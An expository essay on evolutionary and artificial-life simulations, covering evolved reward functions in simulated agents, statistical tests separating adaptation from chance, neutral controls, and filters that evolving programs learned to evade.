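In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. They gave each agent two neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and learning adjusts it throughout the agent's life. The evaluation network uses the same information to score how good the agent's situation is, and it never changes after birth. If the score rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that move in similar circumstances, and if the score falls, it becomes less likely to.

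An agent inherits its evaluation network and the starting state of its action network, but nothing its parent learned. The evaluation network is therefore an evolved drive. If it gives hunger a high score, the agent learns to go hungry, and its line dies out.

The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls they could bump into and carnivores that hunted them. Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

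The original researchers published no statistical tests and few of their settings, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

| What the agents could do | Average survival of the population | Populations still alive at 2,000 steps |
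|---|---|---|
| Learn and evolve | 1,075 steps | 12.0% |
| Learn only | 1,015 steps | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 steps | 3.3% |
| Neither (random moves) | 864 steps | 3.3% |
| Evolve only | 837 steps | 2.3% |

Agents that combined evolution and learning again lasted longest, but only 6 per cent longer than agents that only learned, and agents that only evolved did worse than agents that moved at random. The trials may have been too short for evolution to achieve much. A full store of energy lasts 333 moves in this world, and a whole trial is only about six times that long. Agents that only learned inherited nothing, so selection could not improve their evaluation networks, yet they did nearly as well as agents that combined both. The trials therefore show that learning helped, but provide little evidence about what inherited values add over a long run.

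The evaluation network was also easy to evolve. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, note that it received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. The network only had to rate higher values of both as better.

### How learning hides a bad inheritance

Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit, and it eventually died out. A population can do well for a long time while its genes deteriorate, because learning protects bad genes from selection. Modellers call this protection "shielding" or "the hiding effect".

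Suppose a gene makes newborns walk towards predators, which raises their chance of dying from 0.005 to 0.010 per step. Without learning, carriers live 100 steps on average instead of 200 and leave half as many offspring as non-carriers. If every agent learns to avoid predators by its tenth step, carriers run the extra risk for only ten steps. They then live about 190 steps on average and leave 5 per cent fewer offspring.

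If copying errors create this gene in 2 per cent of births, its share of the population settles where selection removes it as fast as errors add it, which is roughly the error rate divided by the disadvantage. That share is 4 per cent without learning and 42 per cent with it. The population with learning looks healthy, but two-fifths of its newborns depend on learning quickly, and anything that delays their learning will kill many of them.

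Inherited behaviour can shield a bad drive in the same way. An agent born with a strong tendency to flee predators rarely gets near one, so its evaluation network can rate predators as pleasant without doing much harm. Such errors can build up until the tendency to flee weakens, or until agents live long enough for learning to override it.

A builder can look for both faults by altering agents taken from late in a run. Switching off their learning shows the behaviour they inherited. Replacing their action networks with random ones, while keeping their evaluation networks, shows what behaviour they would learn from scratch using their drives.

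### Rewards for eating and moving

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated agents that inherit a reward function but no behaviour, so inherited behaviour cannot protect a bad reward function from selection. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and must learn to move. The world is a walled rectangle with up to 100 food items, which reappear at random places after agents eat them. Agents are discs with two motors and sensors that detect what lies ahead.

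At each step, an agent's energy $e$ changes by

$$\Delta e = n - 0.00002\,|a| - 0.001$$

where $n$ is the number of items it has eaten, $|a|$ is the strength of its motor output, and the last term is the energy it uses to stay alive. Its chance of dying depends on its energy and its age $t$:

$$h(t, e) = \frac{\kappa_h}{1 + \alpha_e \exp(\beta_e e)} + \alpha_t \exp(\beta_t t)$$

The first part is the risk from hunger, which falls along an S-shaped curve as energy rises. The second part is the risk from ageing. It starts at 2 in 10 million per step and is about 55 times as high after a million steps, which is roughly the longest life Kanagawa and Doya expected. The chance of producing a child rises with energy and then levels off:

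$$b(e) = \frac{\kappa_b}{1 + \exp(-\beta_b e)}$$

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, but without it births would fall as energy rises.) The child starts with 40 per cent of its parent's energy, so births create no extra energy. Under these rules, an agent that gains more energy lives longer and has more children.

None of these formulas refers to what the agent finds rewarding. That comes from a separate formula with two inherited weights:

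$$r = w_{\text{food}}\, n + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a|$$

The factor of 0.01 is there because an agent can move at every step but seldom eats. A child inherits its parent's two weights with small random changes and occasional large ones. Kanagawa and Doya expected the food weight to become positive, like pleasure in eating, and the movement weight to become negative, like fatigue.

The program ran five times with different random numbers. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, and began with weights close to zero. The food weight became positive for almost every agent in all five runs, and usually exceeded 4 (the limit was 10). The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, as expected, but strongly positive in the other two.

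Agents with a strongly positive movement weight find vigorous movement rewarding even when it brings no food and so wastes energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this reward helps young agents, because a newborn that has not yet eaten has learned nothing from the food reward, but the movement reward makes it explore from the start. An adult that already knows how to forage would do better without it. Kanagawa and Doya did not compare young and old agents to check this, but they propose letting rewards change between childhood and adulthood.

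The populations survived despite this waste partly because Kanagawa and Doya chose rates of energy loss at which none of ten test populations died out in the first million steps. When they raised the energy used for movement by half, five of ten died out, and when they doubled it, all ten did. Someone designing such a simulation to produce efficient agents could raise this energy use only a little before losing the population.

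The supply of food also mattered. In a smaller world, where food was denser, agents lived 120,668 steps on average, compared with 6,310 in the original world. The food weight stayed only slightly positive, and the movement weight showed no clear tendency. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that too much food stops evolution because agents survive whatever their rewards are. Long lives may also have slowed evolution directly. If agents in a steady population of a given size live 19 times as long, there are a nineteenth as many births in the same period, so selection has far fewer new reward functions to act on. Comparing the two worlds after equal numbers of births would help separate these explanations.

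When food always grew near the centre of the world, agents again lived long and almost nothing evolved. When the food patch moved to a new corner after every 1,000 items eaten, agents lived about as long as in the original world, but the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya think an uneven food supply makes learning more important and so favours rewards that save energy.

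The researchers then added a second kind of food that agents could distinguish from the first. When the second food provided only a fifth as much energy, the weight on it ranged from negative to positive, even though eating it always helped. They suspect that a dislike of poor food keeps agents looking for the better kind. This is plausible because agents in the original world ate about one item per 1,000 steps. At that rate, a detour of more than 200 steps for a poor item would lose more than it gained.

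When the second food was poisonous, its weight became positive in most runs. The agents could sense the poison well enough to avoid it and had enough generations to evolve a dislike of it, but they pursued it anyway. The world contained up to 120 ordinary items and 40 poisonous ones. Kanagawa and Doya give the energy lost to each poisonous item as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another. Even at the higher figure, an agent that ate both kinds in proportion to their numbers would gain an average of 0.6 units per item. Agents could therefore survive despite a taste for poison, because their weight for ordinary food was always strongly positive.

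### Fear, company and attraction to predators

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added a second species that hunts the first. A predator eats any prey that touches its mouth and gains 60 per cent of the prey's energy. Both species inherit four weights:

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\, n + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, \frac{|f|}{F} + 0.1\, w_{\text{prey}}\, s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\, w_{\text{pred}}\, s_{\text{pred}}$$

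$|f|/F$ is the agent's motor output as a share of the maximum. $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 when none is in range to 1 on contact. In prey, a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ works as fear because it punishes the agent for seeing a predator, and a positive $w_{\text{prey}}$ makes the company of other prey rewarding. If an agent's fear weight is as large as its eating weight, ten steps in contact with a predator cancel the reward from one meal.

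Each of the five runs lasted 10.24 million steps, or about 500 generations for the prey and about 50 for the predators. In three runs, most prey evolved to fear predators. In the other two, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding. Predators in those two runs evolved almost no attraction to prey, perhaps because the prey came to them.

The prey that were attracted to predators had also evolved a strong attraction to one another. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected them well enough to make individual fear unnecessary. They looked for support in another run, where the prey had split into two lineages about halfway through. One lineage lived in larger groups and was mostly attracted to predators. The other was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lived side by side for millions of steps, but the more solitary lineage eventually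 outnumbered the other. This shows that both ways of life could persist, but not that grouping saved lives. A builder could test that by comparing death rates among grouped and isolated prey with the same weights.

Kanagawa and Doya next varied how dangerous the predators were by changing the width of their mouths. Prey facing wide-mouthed predators evolved more fear and a stronger liking for company. The wide-mouthed predators often evolved a negative weight for eating. They could still feed because they ate whatever touched their mouths. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the predators' reluctance to eat kept them from wiping out their prey.

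Predators died out in one of the six runs with wide mouths, after about 2 million steps. The number of prey had just fallen sharply, and the predators' weights for eating and for seeing prey had been high. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that greed is risky for predators in this world. If they are right, selection harmed the population, but they did not check this by testing early predators against late ones.

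When food grew faster, most surviving prey were attracted to predators. This result comes from only 5 of 13 runs because extinctions were frequent, so it may better describe the populations that survive where food grows quickly than those that usually evolve there.

The last experiment replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. An agent that touched one lost 10 units of energy. This was a serious loss, but well-fed agents could survive it, and some survived three or four. In all five surviving runs, the agents evolved to find the sight of pitfalls rewarding.

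The likely reason is that uneaten food collected around the pitfalls, so a pitfall was a good sign that food was near. Many agents died there, but those that stayed away found less to eat. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear depends on predators that move, kill and multiply, but their experiment changed all three at once, along with where food was found. A simple test would be to stop food from growing near the pitfalls. If agents then evolved to avoid the pitfalls, that would show the food had caused the attraction.

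### Why selection favours stand-ins for survival

None of the reward functions in these two studies includes survival, partly because Kanagawa and Doya did not make it an option. They chose two to four things an agent could find rewarding, and evolution set the weights. There are also good reasons to expect selection to favour proxies for survival, such as food and fear.

An agent cannot learn from its own death, because it has no later step at which to change its behaviour. A reward of one point for every step alive would not help much, since every action would earn the same point until the one that killed the agent. A fear of predators, by contrast, punishes the agent while it can still turn away.

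Rewarding agents for having offspring is no better. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, considers giving a simulated animal a large reward for each surviving offspring. The animal would learn slowly, because it must first take many unrewarded actions and is unlikely to hit on all of them by chance. Kanagawa and Doya's agents also discount delayed rewards by 0.1 per cent per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away is worth 37 per cent of an immediate one, and one an average lifetime away is worth 0.2 per cent.

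An agent that pursued only its own survival might also stop breeding. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, let agents decide when to mate and rewarded them for energy. The agents learned to lose interest in mating, even though evolution depended on their reproducing. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem. Todd and colleagues' non-breeders had reached the same state through mutation, without learning.

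Some part of the reward has to be inherited. An agent needs a standard for telling better outcomes from worse ones in order to learn, and learning that standard would require another, so Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one must be innate. That standard can only use what the agent can sense, and according to *Learning and evolution*, the senses give only very indirect information about how well an individual is doing. Evolution can turn this information into reward by attaching value to things the agent can sense that have usually accompanied leaving more copies.

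Singh, Lewis and Barto put this idea in a general form in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Let $F(h)$ be the fitness an agent achieves over a life history $h$, and let $h_R$ be the history that results when it learns from the reward function $R$. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness across the environments the agent may face:

$$R^* = \arg\max_R \mathrm{E}\left[F(h_R)\right]$$

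The best reward need not be fitness, because the agent has limited time and ability to learn. In one experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. Fitness depended on eating, but the best reward function they found also rewarded opening boxes. Agents with that reward already knew how to open a box by the time the boxes held food. The researchers selected rewards using a written fitness score, not survival alone, but the same reasoning applies when $F$ is the number of copies an agent leaves.

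An evolved drive can therefore misrepresent the world and still be useful. Batali and Grundy's agents, which also evolved under a written score, developed fairly accurate evaluations with systematic distortions that often improved their behaviour. A reward for movement that gets newborns exploring would be such a distortion, as would a dislike of poor food that keeps agents searching for better food.

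An agent that could foresee its own death and plan to avoid it might gain from valuing survival directly. The agents in these simulations have small networks that respond to what is nearby, so the experiments cannot show whether such a drive would evolve in a more capable agent.

### When a drive stops paying

Learning lets agents cope with some changes in their world but not others. When Kanagawa and Doya kept moving the food patch, a positive food weight remained useful because agents could learn where the food had gone. A change in what is good to eat is harder for agents to handle, because their reward function counts the items they eat regardless of how much energy those items contain. If every item contained no energy, agents would still find eating rewarding and would keep eating until they starved.

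A builder can test for this before it happens by putting agents from late in the simulation in a world where a cue no longer comes with its benefit. That world might contain objects that look like food but hold no energy, or pitfalls with no food around them. If agents keep approaching them after long experience, they are pursuing the cue itself.

After the world changes, selection can correct a drive only if the right mutation appears in time. Suppose agents in Kanagawa and Doya's world eat two distinguishable foods, their drives give each food a weight of 4, and the second food turns poisonous. Learning makes this worse, because the best learners find the most poison. The population needs a child whose weight for that food is negative. Most mutations in this program change a weight by only a few hundredths, but in about one child in 630, the weight is lower than the parent's by 4 or more.

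Suppose the poison doubles the death rate in a population of 140 whose births and deaths had balanced. If births continue at the old rate per agent, the population will produce about 140 more children before it dies out, and the chance that at least one of them has a large enough drop is about 20 per cent. If the poison raises the death rate by only a tenth, the population will produce about 1,400 children, and the chance is nearly 90 per cent. The odds may be better in practice, because smaller drops would also help and each agent would have more food and space as the population shrank. But a population can easily die out while its members are still learning to do what their rewards favour.

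Drives that change with experience can respond faster than drives that change only through mutation. In Bailey's world, agents called Ents learn through reinforcement learning and live among plants that grow by light. An Ent inherits several reward weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much each reward will bring over time. It passes both on to its children, revised according to what happened during its own life, so the children start with drives that reflect their parent's experience.

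Bailey tested populations of Ents by changing their world in ways that threatened their survival. The Ents gave up a harmful behaviour that their rewards had at first favoured, did more of what helped, and responded appropriately to objects they had never encountered. Nobody adjusted the rewards from outside or gave the Ents a reward for surviving. However, the rule Bailey wrote for revising rewards uses only the experience of agents that lived long enough to become parents. If something kills every agent that touches it, no parent has experience of it to pass on, so avoiding it still has to evolve through selection.

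## Telling adaptation from chance

A trait that nearly every agent shares at the end of a run may have spread because it helped, because of luck, or because agents inherited it along with something else that helped. Many simulated agents copy their whole genome at once, so when one useful mutation takes over, every other mutation in that genome takes over with it, an effect biologists call hitchhiking.

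### How often luck decides

Suppose one agent in a population of $N$ is born with a new trait that multiplies its expected number of offspring by $1 + s$. The chance that its descendants eventually replace everyone else is roughly

$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}}$$

This is a version of a formula the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962. It assumes that the population stays the same size, that each agent has one parent, and that each generation replaces the last. When $s$ is zero, the chance is $1/N$.

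In a population of 500, a neutral trait therefore has a 0.002 chance of taking over. An advantage of 0.001 raises the chance to only 0.0032. An advantage of 0.02 raises it to 0.039, so a trait that increases offspring by 2 per cent still dies out 96 times in 100. When agents are born and die one at a time, the same trait has only about half this chance, so luck matters even more.

Useless traits also regularly spread to entire populations. In a larger population, each neutral mutation is less likely to spread to everyone, but more of these mutations arise, and the two effects cancel out. If one newborn in 100 carries a new neutral mutation, a new useless trait spreads to everyone about once every 100 generations.

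One run is therefore weak evidence, however many agents it contains, because they may all have inherited the trait from a single lucky ancestor. Suppose a builder starts each run with 500 agents, one of which carries the trait with a 2 per cent advantage. The builder would need 75 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trait take over at least once. A neutral trait would also take over at least once in 14 per cent of such sets of 75 runs, but twice or more in only about 1 per cent. The builder would need more than 10,000 runs to distinguish an advantage of 0.1 per cent from no advantage in this way.

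In an ordinary run, the same mutation can arise many times, so a useful trait has more chances to spread. The builder can then compare the direction of change across random seeds (the numbers that start the program's random choices). If a trait is equally likely to drift up or down, five runs will all go the same way 1 time in 16, and six runs 1 time in 32, so at least six seeds are needed to meet the usual standard of less than 1 in 20. Kanagawa and Doya's reward for movement rose in two runs and fell in three, so it could not meet that standard on direction alone.

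### Running the same world without selection

Running more seeds doesn't help if copying errors push a trait in one direction, because the trait will then drift the same way in every run. A neutral control run reveals this drift. It has births and deaths at the same moments as the real run, but the program picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die.

In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns used such a control in PolyWorld, where Yaeger had earlier seen cannibals and joggers evolve. They wanted to know whether natural selection favours complex brains, or whether complexity drifts upwards by chance because life starts out simple and cannot get much simpler. Their measure of complexity is high when neurons share information but different groups of them still do different things.

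They made ten normal runs of 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations, and recorded every birth and death. They then started each run again from the same population. At each recorded birth, two random agents became parents, and at each recorded death, a random agent died.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster under natural selection than in the controls. The founding agents could not sustain their numbers, so they had to improve or die out. Complexity then levelled off under natural selection, and the controls overtook it by about step 7,000. The controls were significantly higher from about step 8,000 to the end, at around 0.33 compared with 0.275. In three of the ten runs with natural selection, complexity jumped to roughly the controls' level after step 20,000.

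Yaeger and colleagues conclude that selection first favoured more complexity and then, once agents had a "good enough" solution, favoured keeping it the same. A builder who looked only at the normal runs might have credited selection with the whole rise in complexity, and might have concluded from the final values alone that selection opposed complexity from the start.

The early result is more convincing than the explanation of the later one. Neurons use energy in PolyWorld, so selection may have held complexity down to save it. But by then the controls' genomes had drifted towards an even mix of ones and zeros, and their complexity had levelled off at whatever such a mix produces. The controls therefore no longer showed what chance would do to the evolved agents.

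A control also has to keep its population alive. *Hash Chemistry*, a system that evolves artificial molecules, uses a rule to rate their fitness. *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018) describes controls that replaced this rule with random numbers, and every population died out. Raising the average of the random numbers kept later populations alive, but the paper acknowledges that this was not quite a fair control. A control that copies the recorded births and deaths avoids this problem.

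### Counting which genes last

Yaeger and colleagues chose one trait to measure, but Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, developed a method that doesn't require choosing a trait in advance. The researcher decides what kind of component to follow, such as genes, whole genomes or species, and gives each component a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. The count, $a_i$, is the component's activity. Useful components should reach higher counts because they last longer.

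At each step, the program calculates the number of components present, $D$, and two averages:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i a_i \qquad\qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{a_0 \le a_i \le a_1} a_i$$

The first is mean activity. The second, new activity, includes only components that have recently lasted long enough to look useful. To find that length of time, the researcher runs a neutral control, which Bedau and colleagues call a neutral shadow, and compares how common each level of activity is in the control and the real run. Low levels are more common in the control, and high levels are more common in the real run. The researcher then sets the limits $a_0$ and $a_1$ just below and above the point where the two frequency curves cross.

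This can change the threshold considerably. Researchers had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 in a simulated ecosystem called Ecolab. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that the curves were nearly equal between 10 and 50, so only values above 50 were likely to reflect adaptation.

The last step is to subtract the control's activity from the real run's and classify the long-term trend. Bedau and colleagues applied the method to fossils and to Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. They needed no control for the fossils, because they assumed that any family of species successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted.

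| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All controls, and Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation, frequent interaction and a high charge for staying alive |
| Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

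The subtraction is essential. Without mutation, Echo ends up with a single genome, whose activity rises by one at every step. The same happens in the control, so the rise is not evidence of adaptation.

### Geb and the limits of the test

Geb was the first self-contained artificial system to reach the unbounded class. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon (2001) made 20 runs and tracked the genetic rules that agents actually used to grow their neural networks. In a typical run of six million steps, with more than 580 million births, mean activity kept rising much faster than in the control, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded, so Geb's route to unbounded activity differed from the one in the fossil record.

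Channon then pointed out two faults in the test. The control started out identical to the real population but drifted away from it, a weakness that also affects the later PolyWorld results. And if diversity is bounded, one gene that never disappears is enough to make mean activity rise forever.

He corrected both faults in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006). Every 1,000 steps, the program reset the control to match the real population. A gene gained a point if it survived to the next check only in the real run, and lost a point if it survived only in the control. Useless genes should gain and lose points equally often. The lowest score in any run was above −30, so he treated scores above 30 as evidence of usefulness. He also required the median score to keep rising, so that a few old genes could not determine the result. Geb passed again, although five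 of the 20 runs failed. In three of them the population effectively died out, and in the other two the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

The revised control made a large difference in De Pinho and Sinapayen's *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (2026), which studied a world where agents eat one another and clone themselves when they have enough energy. Before the control was subtracted, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs. Afterward, it was bounded in all 20, and new activity was mostly zero.

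The populations may still have adapted. Most of the random agents that started each run died without offspring, while their successors sustained a population. The threshold may also have been too strict, because it depends on the lowest score in the run. In a typical run even the median score was well below zero, so a useful gene would have needed a very high score to meet the threshold.

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) argue in *The MODES Toolbox* that it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without interesting evolution. Activity increases when selection preserves an old gene as well as when it spreads a new one. Even the median can rise forever if selection does no more than preserve slightly over half the genes. They add that controls are hard to build because the researcher has to find every point in the program where selection occurs.

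*A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) cites experiments in which Stout and Spector tried to get unlifelike systems into the top class. They used random drift, fixed scores and scores that changed at regular intervals, but every attempt failed. Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the revised test. This suggests that passing is harder than Dolson and colleagues say, but it doesn't address their point about preserved genes.

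*Flow-Lenia* (2025), which studies evolving patterns in a continuous grid world, uses a measure that increases only when a component's share of the population grows. This excludes periods when nothing changes, but a share can still grow by chance.

Activity can also be unbounded without producing much complexity. Channon extrapolated from Geb's results that the most complex agent in a world of 6.4 quadrillion agents would use only about 53 genes. A human has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes.

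A high score doesn't show that a gene is useful, because a hitchhiking gene can outlast its copy in the control. The statistics also don't show what a gene does. Both are basic problems for someone who wants a particular behaviour. In Geb, the networks soon became so complicated that Channon found it impossible in practice to identify new behaviours. He recommends watching what agents do as well as calculating statistics.

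### Removing the trait

A builder can test a behaviour directly by disabling it in half of a group of evolved agents, then letting the two kinds compete in the same world with copying errors switched off.

Starting with equal numbers of carriers and non-carriers greatly reduces the effect of luck. In a population of 500, a trait with an advantage of 0.02 wins almost every such contest, and one with an advantage of 0.001 wins about 62 per cent. Around 130 contests would usually be enough to detect the smaller advantage, compared with more than 10,000 runs if each starts from a single carrier.

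If agents with the trait beat agents without it more often than they lose, the trait helps in the present world. If they lose more often, the trait is harmful now, and either it probably spread by hitchhiking or luck, or the world has changed since it spread. If neither side wins more often, the trait makes little difference now but may have helped earlier. Repeating the contest among agents saved while the trait was spreading would show whether it did.

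Disabling a behaviour can damage something else, especially in a neural network where one connection serves several purposes. The builder should therefore make a change of similar size elsewhere in the networks of the agents used for comparison. A test can also miss a vital growth rule in Geb, because useful rules often have many spare copies in the genome and deleting one copy might have no effect.

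Contests should also include the other types that normally share the world. Sannier and Goodman's nomads, for example, could not survive without farmers, so a trait that helps nomads could look useless in a contest that left farmers out.

### Moving agents to a changed world

Removing a trait shows whether it helps, but not why. Travelling might help agents by leading them to food or away from crowds. To find out which, the builder can change one feature of the world, predict the result, and repeat the removal contest there. If travelling helps only because it leads to food, its advantage should disappear when every cell contains food. If the advantage remains, travelling must help in some other way, as obstacle avoidance must have done for Pichler's agents in the world without obstacles.

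Changing the world also tests how general a behaviour is. If agents still find food after the builder moves it to unfamiliar places, they are probably sensing it. If they keep following paths that suited the old layout, they have evolved a routine that worked only there. Changing several features at once makes failure hard to interpret, because agents that can find food may still starve for some other reason.

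### Bringing back the ancestor

If the builder has saved agents regularly, the contest between early and late agents that helps to diagnose an extinction can also test a single trait. The most useful opponent for an agent with the trait is its last ancestor without it. The random agents that began the run differ from their descendants in many other ways, so beating them shows only that the population has adapted in some respect.

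If the descendants beat their recent ancestor, the trait or another mutation from the same period helped. If the contests are even, the trait probably spread by luck. If the ancestor wins, either the trait spread despite selection or the population has changed which traits succeed, as in the cycle of grazers, raiders and armoured grazers. The builder can distinguish these two explanations by introducing a few ancestors among many descendants, then a few descendants among many ancestors, and repeating both tests with agents saved at other times.

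When one of Geb's populations stopped reproducing and only turned and tried to kill, Channon added a few agents from other runs, and they quickly displaced the residents. He concluded that a freak mutation had spread because the world was too small to hold more than one or two species.

With saved agents, the builder can also replay the run from just before the trait appeared, using new random seeds, and do the same with neutral controls. If the trait spreads much more often in these replays than in the controls, selection favoured it or something that usually accompanies it. If it spreads equally often in both, chance is enough to explain it.

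### A checklist for the intended behaviour

1. Before the run, write down what the behaviour is, how to measure it, and what result would count as failure.
2. Use at least six seeds, and more if the expected advantage is small. Count each run as one observation.
3. Check whether the behaviour increases more than in a neutral control that the program regularly resets to match the real population.
4. Disable the behaviour and see whether the altered agents lose to unaltered ones. If they don't, look for spare copies before blaming luck or hitchhiking.
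5. Change the feature of the world that the behaviour is meant to deal with. If the advantage does not change as predicted, the behaviour may be serving another purpose.
6. Compete the agents against their last ancestor without the behaviour, with each side starting as the rare one.
7. Watch the agents. A trait can pass every statistical test and still turn out to be a different behaviour from the one the builder wanted.

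## Correcting a run: filters, minimum standards and added tasks

A builder whose population fails those checks can revise the rules for energy, birth and death, as Yaeger did when he made parents supply their offspring's energy. The builder can also add a filter that removes unwanted agents, a minimum standard that agents must meet before they breed, or a task that improves an agent's chance of becoming a parent. Each addition turns part of the builder's intent into a rule, and selection then acts on that rule as written.

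### When to leave a run alone

Some surprising runs need no correction because the surprise suits the builder's purpose, as the parasites in Tierra suited Ray's. A builder who only wants to see what a set of rules produces has little reason to interfere unless the population dies out or stops evolving.

A builder who wants a particular behaviour should first check whether the unwanted one is crowding it out. Two types can persist side by side, and one may depend on the other. In Sannier and Goodman's world, a builder who wanted agents that travel might have removed the farmers, which stayed put, and would probably have lost the nomads too.

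### Filters that evolution gets past

Lehman and colleagues recount that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how its self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the advantage of tolerating mutations from the faster copying that programs gain by performing certain computing tasks, so he added a filter to stop faster copying from evolving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

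Copying rates held steady at first and then rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but rates still rose, because programs evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performs a task half the time has an even chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

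A program can pass such a test by copying slowly all the time or only during the test. Programs that slow down only for the test leave more copies afterwards, so they spread. Programs that pass by luck can also spread, because the filter tests a program only when it mutates. Suppose the filter deletes half the mutants of some type, and the survivors multiply 20 per cent faster per generation than other programs. If few of their copies carry new mutations, the survivors make up the loss in four generations, since $0.5 \times 1.2^4$ is about 1.04.

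Any filter adds a cause of death, so inherited traits that help agents escape it will spread. Before adding one, a builder can ask how an agent could most easily survive it while keeping the advantage the filter is meant to remove. Measuring agents in the world where they live makes evasion harder, because they have no separate test to recognise.

### A death rule that may have backfired

*Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution* (Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar, 2026) describes an attempt to keep a population of simulated robots from dying out or growing out of control. The four-legged robots walked around a square world, 25 metres on a side. They could mate only inside circular zones, and each zone moved as soon as a mating took place in it. A robot started with 100 units of energy, lost 5 per generation plus an additional amount with each mating, and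 died when it had none left.

Every run began with 30 robots and stopped if the population reached 0 or 100. All the populations died out with 9 mating zones, while 85 per cent reached 100 with 17. Extinction and growth to the limit were about equally likely between 14 and 15 zones, but even there populations did not settle at an intermediate size. The rules don't make deaths rise or births fall as the world fills up, so a population that starts to grow keeps growing.

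Peterson and colleagues then made death depend on crowding. A robot's chance of dying in each generation became

$$P = 0.01 + 0.1\left(1 - e^{-\rho/\rho_c}\right)$$

where $\rho$ measures how many robots are close by and $\rho_c$ sets how quickly the risk rises with crowding. This worked in one respect, because 262 of 270 runs lasted the full 100 generations. But the robots got worse at walking, which the program measured by testing each robot alone.

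Peterson and colleagues think the new rule put good walkers at a disadvantage. Robots have to gather in the zones to mate, and gathering now kills them. Poor walkers stay isolated and survive, though they rarely breed.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that walking well made too little difference. Even at the highest risk, 11 per cent per generation, a robot lives about nine generations, which leaves time to breed. Fifteen zones with a radius of 2 metres cover up to 30 per cent of the world, so a robot that hardly moves will often be in one. If selection did little to preserve good walking, copying errors would have degraded it, and walking would decline just as fast in a neutral control run.

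The paper also concludes that only deaths decided by fitness kept the population stable without harming the robots' walking. That rule kept the best 30 robots in each generation, which fixed the population's size whatever the ranking measured, so keeping 30 at random might have been just as stable. Robots in those runs could also mate at any distance. Peterson and colleagues suggest limiting births in future, for example by capping how many robots each zone can support or requiring a robot to have enough energy before it mates. Either change would control numbers without killing robots that had found a mate.

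### Minimum standards

In 2010, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed the minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition for breeding. They intended it for novelty search, which selects agents for behaving in new ways. A robot that can leave its maze can keep finding new places forever, so they required robots to stay inside.

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) point out that many artificial worlds already have an unstated minimal criterion. In PolyWorld, for instance, creatures have to live long enough to mate. The strictness of such a condition is hard to vary on its own, so Soros and colleagues used Chromaria, a world where the experimenter sets it directly.

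Each creature in Chromaria has a coloured body and a neural network that steers it. The creature starts where its parent settled and must move away and settle, or "plant", on ground whose mix of colours resembles its own. If the match is close enough, its body becomes part of the ground and the program gives it offspring. Otherwise, the program removes it. Every creature that passes can breed, so a creature gains nothing by outdoing the others.

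Soros and colleagues changed only how close the match had to be. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. To measure variety, they sorted the creatures' bodies into 216 colour classes and counted how many classes appeared during a run.

| Match required | Runs | Average colour classes filled | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Little change from the first creature |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady change, with some creatures steering by colour and others by compass |
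| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Simple paths, crashes into walls, and eventually no planting at all |

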